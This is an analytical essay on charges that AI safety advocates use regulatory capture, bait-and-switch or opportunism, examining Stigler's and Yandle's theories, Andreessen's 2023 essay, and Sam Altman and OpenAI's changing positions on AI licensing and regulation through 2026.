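# Charges of Bait-and-Switch and Opportunism Against AI Safety Advocates, 2023–2026

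## What the critics allege and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates are the people, nonprofits, funders and companies that publicly argue for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. Many stress existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control. Their proposals range from safety testing to licences for the largest AI models and, most restrictive, a pause in development.

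Since 2023, some opponents of AI safety advocates have said that the danger is exaggerated or that the proposed rules would do more harm than good. Others have accused the advocates of dishonesty, saying their stated fear hides a desire for market protection, publicity or political control, or an ideological agenda. Investors, officials, rival companies, left-wing researchers and occasionally other safety advocates have made this accusation. They often point out that the warnings have focused at different times on extinction, biological weapons, children, jobs and data centres.

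### Who stands accused

The accused have little in common except that they warn about the dangers of AI. Some are researchers, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Some are nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk the same year. Many nonprofits depend on funders, several of whom come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Anthropic is also accused, as a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. These groups are easy to conflate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists tech executives alongside academics, politicians and philanthropists among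 the signatories of the Center's statement.

Critics often treat safety advocates as one group. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts "AI safety advocates" as the "Baptists" in Bruce Yandle's model, the sincere moral campaigners who support the same rule as quiet profiteers. Anthropic fits that role awkwardly, since it sells the product that the rule would govern.

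Lumping people together in this way creates contradictions that no one person is responsible for. If a professor says that AI may kill everyone and a company says that its new model is safe to sell, the two statements look hypocritical only to someone who treats both speakers as "doomers", the critics' label for people who warn of AI catastrophe. Lumping also attributes one person's motives to another. A company can profit from a rule that keeps competitors out, but a professor has no competitors in that sense, though she may have a grant or a reputation at stake. A funder who owns shares in an AI company does have the same motive as the company, and critics are right to ask about those shares.

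### Four charges

The best-known charge is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the industry it governs, often by keeping out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The bait-and-switch charge is that advocates win support for a rule by giving one reason in public while pursuing another that they do not disclose. Guillaume Lajoie, an AI researcher affiliated with the Montreal institute Mila, made a milder version of the charge in a 2023 interview. He said that when he doubts extinction, people who take it seriously tend to "bring up other risks that are not existential, but which are very bad". He was complaining that they shift their argument, while the full charge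 also alleges a hidden purpose.

Other critics say that fear of AI is good publicity, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructing the popular case against talk of existential risk, list "Increased hype and investment in AI" first among the alleged effects of such talk. The publicity claim is one form of the opportunism charge, which holds that advocates use a fear, event or cause to gain money, influence or publicity.

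R Street describes a "diverse ecosystem" that "stokes these concerns" to advance policy. The charge of a hidden funding network starts from a similar picture and adds that a few donors fund groups that present themselves as independent, so the public mistakes one opinion for many. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the donors funded the groups, that the funding was concealed, and that it affected what the groups say.

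Each charge can be true while the others are false. For example, a company may openly seek protection from rivals, and a nonprofit may hide its purpose without making money from it.

### What regulatory capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why industries seek regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, firms want to use the state's power to coerce, and they seek four things from it: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing.

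An industry usually gains more from entry control than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Stigler's examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries get the rules they want because each voter loses little from a bad rule and has little reason to study it, while the firms gain a great deal. A licence for training large AI models would be an entry control in Stigler's sense, so the suspicion has a basis in respected economic theory.

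Stigler also wrote that a regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, though he thought such burdens exceptional. His evidence was weaker than his language suggested. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. In his analysis of American truck-weight limits in the 1930s, states where railways hauled freight over short distances, and so competed with trucks, set stricter limits. Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the pattern also fits ordinary concern for public safety, because states with longer hauls tend to be sparsely populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

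A rule can also both protect the public and favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug firms bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and the American banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. So evidence that an AI rule would burden start-ups more than large firms shows a drawback of the rule, but it doesn't show why its supporters want it.

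In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues widen the concept of capture to include any policy outcome that is against the public interest and caused by industry influence, whether that outcome is strict rules, weak rules or no rules. They note that most AI commentators mean only Stigler's version, in which incumbents back strict rules to block entrants. The policy experts in their 17 interviews mostly feared instead that industry would get regulation that was too weak. Most of those experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn that the accusation can be premature while a debate is still running. Capture is also hard to diagnose because the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, and nobody can identify an outcome "against the public interest" without choosing among them.

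Left-wing critics of the industry use the wider meaning of regulatory capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied those instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it goes against the national interest. These researchers therefore treat the standard case against AI regulation as a sign of capture. They note that their study describes news coverage and does not measure how much capture occurs. Sacks and Birhane use the same term for opposite fears, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

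Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who know they lack expertise may turn to AI firms for help, because the technology changes fast and a few firms hold most of the resources and knowledge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise grants that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Accusing someone of a capture *strategy* therefore requires evidence of intent, beyond the evidence needed to show capture.

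### The motte-and-bailey complaint

In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold one when the attacker leaves. The name comes from a type of castle with a poorly defended courtyard (the bailey) beside a tower on a mound (the motte). Dhanya Sridhar, another Mila researcher, saw this manoeuvre in debates about AI. She said the people she spoke with would begin with an AI system that has goals of its own, then replace it with a human organisation that uses a powerful AI, which is an easier danger to believe in.

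Both dangers have long appeared in the literature. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse, for example by someone who wants to build a biological weapon, from an AI system pursuing goals that clash with human interests. Misuse requires a system that spreads expert knowledge, while the rogue-AI scenario typically assumes general intelligence at or above the human level. A speaker who raises both dangers has not replaced one argument with the other.

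The complaint has merit when someone uses evidence for one pathway to support claims about the other. Evidence that a chatbot helps a novice with laboratory work supports controls on that help, but it gives almost no support to a claim that AI systems will seize power. Sridhar's objection applies to a speaker who uses it that way. Loose vocabulary makes this mistake easy, and Swoboda and colleagues find it in both camps. Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, while Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, conflates "existential threats" with "long-term risks".

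### The five questions

Five questions help to tell a real inconsistency from a misreading, and they apply in the same form to every dispute of this kind.

1. Did the same speaker say both things?
2. Do the statements contradict each other, or do they name two risks at once?
3. Did the speaker disclose the aim at the time?
4. Did new evidence prompt the change?
5. Did the speaker act as the alleged motive predicts?

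Asking who made each statement guards against treating different people as one group. An organisation is responsible for what its officers say and for the letters it signs, but not for what everyone who shares its concerns says. Checking whether two statements contradict each other requires reading the full sentences, with their conditions, since "AI could cause extinction" and "AI harms children now" can both be true.

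The bait-and-switch charge depends mainly on whether advocates disclosed their other reasons. Campaigners have long led with the reason most likely to move their audience, and this isn't deceptive if their other reasons are on public record. A study can explain why a speaker changed position only if it appeared after the speaker's first statement, or if the speaker plausibly learned of it after making that statement.

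Conduct is the hardest evidence to read, because most conduct fits more than one motive. Suppose a company interested only in protection from competitors would back a licensing law eight times in ten, and a sincerely worried company six times in ten. The company's support multiplies the odds of the selfish explanation by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so an observer who thought that explanation 50 per cent likely should move to 57. If the company also fights an exemption for small firms, which the selfish company would do nine times in ten and the worried one three times in ten, that fact alone would triple the odds and move the same observer from 50 per cent to 75. The figures are made up, but they show why observers should look for conduct that a sincere speaker would probably have avoided.

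### One example, two endings

Suppose the director of a nonprofit called Northgate asks a legislature in spring to require a licence for training the largest AI models, arguing that such a system might escape human control. In autumn she campaigns for the same licence, arguing that chatbots harm children. A critic posts clips of the two arguments side by side and calls it a bait-and-switch.

In one version of the story, the critic is right. The director spoke for Northgate both times. In spring she told the legislators that existing chatbots posed no danger that could justify a licence, and in autumn she said that they did. In a summer memo, Northgate told donors that voters were indifferent to runaway AI but that concern for children would get the same bill passed. It said nothing like this in public. The studies she cited in autumn had all been published before her spring testimony, in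 which she quoted two of them. When a legislator then proposed a bill to protect children through age checks, without any licence, she worked to defeat it. Someone who cared chiefly about children would probably have supported that bill, or at least tried to amend it.

In the other version, the clips are the same but the record behind them differs, and the critic has misread an ordinary change of emphasis. A university researcher on the same panel said that chatbots posed no danger, and the critic confused the two witnesses. The director named two risks and did not contradict herself. Her written testimony in spring mentioned children in its fourth paragraph, and Northgate's website has listed the licence as its goal for years. Over the summer a court released company records that showed harm to young users, which explains the new emphasis. When the age-check bill comes up, she supports it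 and says she still wants the licence.

Real disputes are rarely this clear. A speaker may contradict herself through carelessness, with no hidden aim, or may disclose her aim in a document that almost nobody reads, so the answers can't be added up into a score. A contradiction that the evidence doesn't explain establishes inconsistency, but establishing a bait-and-switch also requires showing concealment.

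### What a motive proves

Even if the director deceived people, large AI models might still escape human control, and the licence might still be a good idea. To conclude otherwise is a circumstantial ad hominem, an argument that a claim is false because the speaker has a reason to make it. The argument fails because people with something to gain often say true things. Rejecting every measure that a suspect person supports would also let that person turn sceptics against a measure by pretending to support it.

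A speaker's motive affects how far to trust her when the audience has to take her word. If a frontier developer announces that its unreleased model can help build a weapon, outsiders cannot check the claim, so it is reasonable to ask what the company gains from the announcement. The speaker's interests matter far less when readers can inspect an argument's premises. For example, a paper by Swoboda and colleagues finds a leading objection to the existential-risk debate "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, but a reader can follow the reasoning premise by premise without considering his employer. Some extra checking of the choice of examples is fair, since an author with a stake may notice favorable evidence sooner.

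Self-interest is a reason to discount the accusers' claims too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some claims of regulatory capture, particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests, and they cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. An investor in young AI companies gains if lawmakers come to see safety rules as a plot by incumbents, just as an incumbent may gain from the rules. When a dispute depends on a company's private test results, having an independent laboratory rerun the test is more useful than arguing about the company's character, because the company's reasons for announcing the result then no longer bear on whether it is right.

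## Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers" argument of 2023

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups, used Bruce Yandle's model of Baptists and bootleggers to criticize the people calling for AI regulation. Most of his accusation of bad faith comes from changes he made to the model.

### Yandle's model

The economist Yandle went to work for the US government in 1976, reviewing rules that federal agencies proposed. He expected regulators who knew no economics and companies that hated regulation. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he describes his surprise at finding that many regulators knew quite a lot of economics, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

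He concluded that neither side was pursuing efficiency. Regulators wanted to keep their own costs down, including the costs of making mistakes, enforcing the rule and annoying legislators, so a simple rule that applied to everyone suited them. Companies and workers wanted protection from competition and technological change.

His example was Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobbied for these laws, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them too because they had no legal competitors on Sundays. Both groups gained, and the regulators were content with a law that was easy to administer.

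Bootleggers need Baptists because a politician cannot tell voters that he closed the bars to enrich smugglers, but he can publicly cite the Baptists' moral campaign. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone, and that bootleggers can count on Baptists to monitor enforcement. The two groups disagree over the details. Baptists might gladly ban drinking on Sundays as well as selling, but bootleggers would never support a drinking ban, since it would ruin their best day for sales.

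Yandle's 1983 article doesn't explicitly call the Baptists sincere, but the model makes little sense unless they were. If they had secretly been selling liquor too, there would have been one group of profiteers and no moral cover. In 1999 Yandle wrote that the Baptists acted on moral grounds while the bootleggers were "simply in it for the money". Lee likewise says in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that narrow self-interest did not explain the Baptists' support.

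Bootleggers can also profit from a rule whether or not it does any good. When courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had plenty of its own trees, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 per cent more than a year earlier. The owls still kept their habitat. Yandle's other main example turned out worse for the Baptists. A 1977 American law required all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal, to install costly scrubbers to clean their exhaust. Producers of dirty coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups, though Yandle thought some lovers of clean air had no reason to celebrate.

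### Andreessen's essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) begins with the benefits he expects from AI, such as a patient tutor for every child and faster scientific discovery. He then calls public alarm about AI a moral panic. He grants that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but asks whether the people demanding new laws are as selfless as they appear.

Andreessen's Baptists are the people who believe that AI threatens human existence. He accepts that they are sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source AI. The essay came out a month after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that powerful models require licences, but Andreessen does not name him or anyone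 else as a bootlegger. In a podcast that summer he said that big companies "want a government-protected cartel". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports that a spokesperson for his firm, a16z, declined to say which companies he meant.

Andreessen then claims that the bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, so the reform ends in a cartel and the Baptists wonder what went wrong. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. He says reformers wanted an end to banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger than in 2008. This is only one case, and the banks' growth does not show that they wrote the law or that the law caused the growth. Confino grants that many experts share Andreessen's low opinion of the act, but points out that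 the regional banking crisis of 2023 exposed weaknesses outside the giant banks.

Andreessen then says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he considers five feared risks. He rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He argues that AI is "math – code – computers" with no wants of its own, and that those who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. He accepts the fifth risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but would address it by enforcing existing laws, which already forbid making a bioweapon, and by using AI for defence. He would let big companies, start-ups and open-source developers build as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open source.

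Andreessen disagrees with safety advocates about the remedy for misuse more than about the danger. His demand for a testable claim about extinction is reasonable, but he struggled to meet it himself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer asked what would change his mind, and he suggested an AI that built its own chip factories or one that hired a hitman to kill him. Safety advocates could reply that such evidence would arrive only after the loss of control they want to prevent.

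### Paid experts and cults

Andreessen says that motives are not enough, but he returns to them because he considers the warnings so extreme. He offers three suspicions. The first is that Baptists who build or fund AI confess guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, and he tells readers to watch what they do and ignore what they say. The second is that some Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them. "They are paid to be doomers," he writes of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers. The third is that concern about AI risk has become a cult, which he likens to earlier movements that expected the end of the world.

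The second and third suspicions conflict. A member of a doomsday cult believes what she says, so the more a researcher resembles one, the less likely she is to say it for the salary. Neither suspicion fits Yandle's model well, because the bootlegger in that model profits when a rule hurts competitors, and a university researcher has no competitors to shut out. The claim that she lives off public fear is a charge of opportunism and needs its own evidence.

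A salary is poor evidence that an expert is insincere, because sincere experts also have to earn a living. In his remark about paid attacks, Andreessen links to a Stanford report on AI, among other sources. The essayist Alan Jacobs, in hostile marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that the report's researchers already worked at Stanford and found many benefits as well as some dangers. Jacobs also applies the salary test to Andreessen, who gets richer the more AI succeeds. Andreessen does disclose that his firm backs AI engineers, but by his own test he is a bootlegger for the opposite policy.

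Yandle once described bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", meaning businesses that borrow a moral cause, such as the American corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming. Andreessen instead counts moral campaigners as profiteers. He also leaves out Yandle's observation that the Baptists usually get something they want, so a reader of the essay could easily conclude that any rule that profits someone is a swindle. I think Fortune (2023) treated him fairly when it found strawmen in the essay but judged the analogy worth some thought.

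### Ng, LeCun and the replies

The AI scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a related charge in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought licensing would crush innovation but favoured "thoughtful regulation".

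Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture in a post of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces. Addressing Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, he said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun feared that a few companies would control what everyone reads and sees.

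LeCun's version is the closest of the three to Yandle's, because he separates the executives from the scientists and accuses the scientists only of being useful to the executives. Ng goes further and says the companies produce the fear. But Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Andreessen calls the founding text of the "doomers", appeared in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Companies may have amplified the fear, but they did not create it. Not every large company promoted the fear, either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI.

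Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, in an interview that NBC Chicago carried days before a British summit on AI safety. DeepMind was advising the British government on AI at the time, so it was fair to ask, and a denial from an interested party does little to settle the question. LeCun also had an interest, since his employer, Meta, released its models for others to build on and had Andreessen on its board. Wei and colleagues, who doubted the sincerity of a16z's talk of regulatory capture, listed LeCun alongside the firm.

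In a podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told him that year not to fund AI start-ups, because the government intended to work with two or three large companies. The meetings were private and he had money in start-ups, so testimony from the officials or a written record would be much stronger evidence than his recollection. Even if he recalled the meetings accurately, they would show only what some officials wanted, not whether companies had lobbied for that policy or campaigners had secretly wished for it.

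### Who bears the cost of a rule

The economic core of Andreessen's argument is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $2 million a year for lawyers, tests and paperwork. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. The large company might reasonably regard $2 million as a cheap way to be rid of a competitor.

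Exempting small firms changes the result. California's SB 53, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows the same hypothetical rule with a threshold of that size.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
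| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The start-up now has a small advantage over both of the others. A company with $600 million still pays 33 times as large a share as the giant, but a third of one per cent is unlikely to drive it out of business. Exemptions of this kind also favour newcomers, whereas Yandle's clues that bootleggers are at work include stricter requirements for newcomers and "grandfather" clauses, which spare existing firms from a new rule.

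Exempting small firms does not address everything Ng and LeCun feared. Many small firms build on open models released by large companies. If a rule made a large company liable for whatever others did with its model, the company might stop releasing models, and start-ups that relied on them would lose that supply even though they were exempt. Critics concerned about open source therefore need to examine the duties on release, and those concerned about paperwork need to examine the exemption threshold.

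Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a young company funded by investors. For a firm that spends $1 billion on a single training run, another $2 million would be a small expense, even if it had no revenue yet. The example is most alarming when the rule covers companies that spend far less.

### What insiders told researchers

Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy by interviewing people who watch them at work. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

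Agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which industry money steers university research, came up in ten, and information management, mainly the withholding of facts about AI systems, came up in nine. The social or technical status of company executives came up in seven interviews, as did industry's influence on the media.

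Much of the agenda-setting that interviewees described was against regulation. Companies told policymakers that rules would make America lose its race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposed. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to protect from competitors, though this reason has weakened as their revenues have grown. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions. The third, a former congressional staffer, came closer to Andreessen's view, suggesting that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

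The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and the figures count how many interviews raised a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may also have prompted some answers. Nobody from the companies took part, so the account of their motives is second-hand. The study covers only harmful influence by industry, so it offers no evidence about the aims of nonprofits or academics who campaign for regulation.

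### What would count against the argument

If AI companies are bootleggers, they should want strict rules in private as well as in public, defend the details that hurt newcomers, and resist exemptions for small firms. For the first few years, the evidence mostly pointed the other way. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports that all the American frontier developers opposed strong regulation to varying degrees, and that those other than Anthropic also supported preemption, a federal override of state laws, even without an adequate federal framework to replace them.

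*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator, but says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. It suggests other possible bootleggers whose business AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. Andreessen's essay describes housing, education and health care as the sectors most resistant to new technology and most shielded from it by government, but does not cast them as bootleggers. A profession that wants to keep AI out of its work would nonetheless fit Yandle's model better than a company that wants to sell AI.

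More recent evidence is more favorable to Andreessen's argument. By July 2026 the leaders of the biggest AI companies had moved closer together in support of regulation, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the people with the most money and computing power were "the ones lobbying hardest for regulation". It added that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This matches Andreessen's prediction, but a genuinely alarmed company would also ask for regulation. The terms each company seeks for smaller rivals should help show whether it is acting from alarm or self-interest.

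None of these tests can show that a sincere campaigner has a hidden aim. Even if every chief executive Andreessen had in mind wanted a cartel, the researchers who supported the same rule would still have supported it for the reasons they gave, just as the Baptists did while the bootleggers profited. One of Wei's interviewees described how industry can fund people whose genuine convictions already suit it, "rather than paying them to change their view". In that case, only the funder has an ulterior motive. To show that the person funded had committed a bait-and-switch, a critic would need a private statement or an action at odds with that person's public reasons, and Andreessen's essay offers no such evidence about any campaigner.

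## Altman on licensing and Musk on the pause letter

Sam Altman did not stand by the licensing proposal he made to the US Senate in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", and in September 2026 his company, OpenAI, called for mandatory national rules. Critics who regard warnings about AI as a business tactic can readily cite this record. They can also cite Elon Musk, who founded an AI company in the same month that he signed a public letter asking such companies to pause.

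### The licence Altman proposed

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, for example to check that it could not copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results.

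Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, rather than for the models of the day. He said such AI might take a long time to arrive. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, without slowing start-ups or open-source developers, who would still have some rules to follow. He volunteered this exemption, which weakened the suspicion that he wanted a licence to keep newcomers out, although a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would still have needed one.

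Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. A licensing agency can refuse permission, while registration may only require developers to report that a model exists. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman said the threshold could be based on a system's size or on what it can do, and he preferred the second. A model might need a licence if it could manipulate people or help create new biological agents.

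Altman said licensing was needed because more powerful models would bring greater risks, and "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". But he also warned that an agency might slow American industry so much that China moved ahead.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company testifying, disagreed with Altman, opposing a new agency and calling for rules on particular uses of AI. The third witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, supported licensing but warned that a badly designed system could keep out small companies while achieving nothing.

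### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

While Altman toured world capitals calling for regulation, OpenAI was on record asking the EU for less of it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they feared the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight.

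That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, was not inherently high-risk, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also asked officials to scrap an amendment covering AI that produces text or images a person could mistake for human work, and to let companies make safety updates without a long official assessment first. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that left out the amendment and gave "foundation models", the large systems that companies like OpenAI build, a shorter list of duties.

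An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had requested the company's comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but rejected proposals to make them the legal minimum.

The Brussels requests don't contradict the Senate proposal, since they concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2, which were far below any threshold Altman had in mind. OpenAI also made them eight months before he testified, so they were not a retreat from his licensing proposal. They are in tension, though, with Altman's statement in Washington that the pressure should be on companies like his. OpenAI's case in Brussels was much the same as that of Microsoft and Google, which wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that apply AI to a risky purpose, not on the companies that build general-purpose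 models.

The opposition was also partly public before TIME reported it. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew. But the public had not seen the white paper, and anyone who heard only his general calls for regulation would have had a misleading idea of what the company wanted.

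### The letter against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required extra safety checks for models that cost more than $100 million to train. In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear threats, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California.

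Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon did not call any safety duty unreasonable. Kwon did object to the powers the bill gave state officials, but on the grounds that they worked for a state.

Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so a preference for federal rules was not new. But Kwon did not ask for the licence again. The federal measures he praised were an executive order that he described as containing voluntary commitments, a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute congressional backing, and bills on research and education. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter attacking the company's opposition.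 They had reason to be annoyed, because a company that wants binding rules only from Congress has, in practice, none to obey in years when Congress passes none.

### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race against China. A senator asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to an automated transcript from Coconote. He had just said he wanted sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described his audience as largely friendly and deferential.

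On a charitable reading, Altman's two positions are consistent. The senator's question was loaded and referred to approval for AI in general, while the 2023 licence would have applied only to systems above a high threshold. Someone could want a licence for the most dangerous models and dread a European approval process for all the rest.

But a licence to release a model is prior approval, and according to the transcript Altman made no exception for the models he had once wanted to license. Another answer that day makes the charitable reading harder to accept. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, its standards agency, to support the development of AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be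 helpful." In 2023 he had wanted a government body to set standards that could keep a model off the market. This is the clearest contradiction in his record, and Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) was right to compare the two hearings.

### The return to mandatory rules

OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. In February, at a summit in India, Altman called for "something like the IAEA", the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Hours later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed to the Hindustan Times that the company endorsed global rules. The newspaper's article, *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, noted that Lehane outlined something much weaker, a network of national institutes with advisory powers. In the same interview, Lehane criticised a "dark, doomer" philosophy that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

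By July, OpenAI was supporting frontier safety laws in the states. Lehane called this "reverse federalism", and his *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described this support as a backup strategy, adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was struggling. Even so, the Illinois law requires outside audits of AI developers, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, said he was pleasantly surprised.

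The largest step came on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, and would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" but not to start-ups. He cited a jump in capabilities, including those of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that governments should agree on when development ought to slow or stop.

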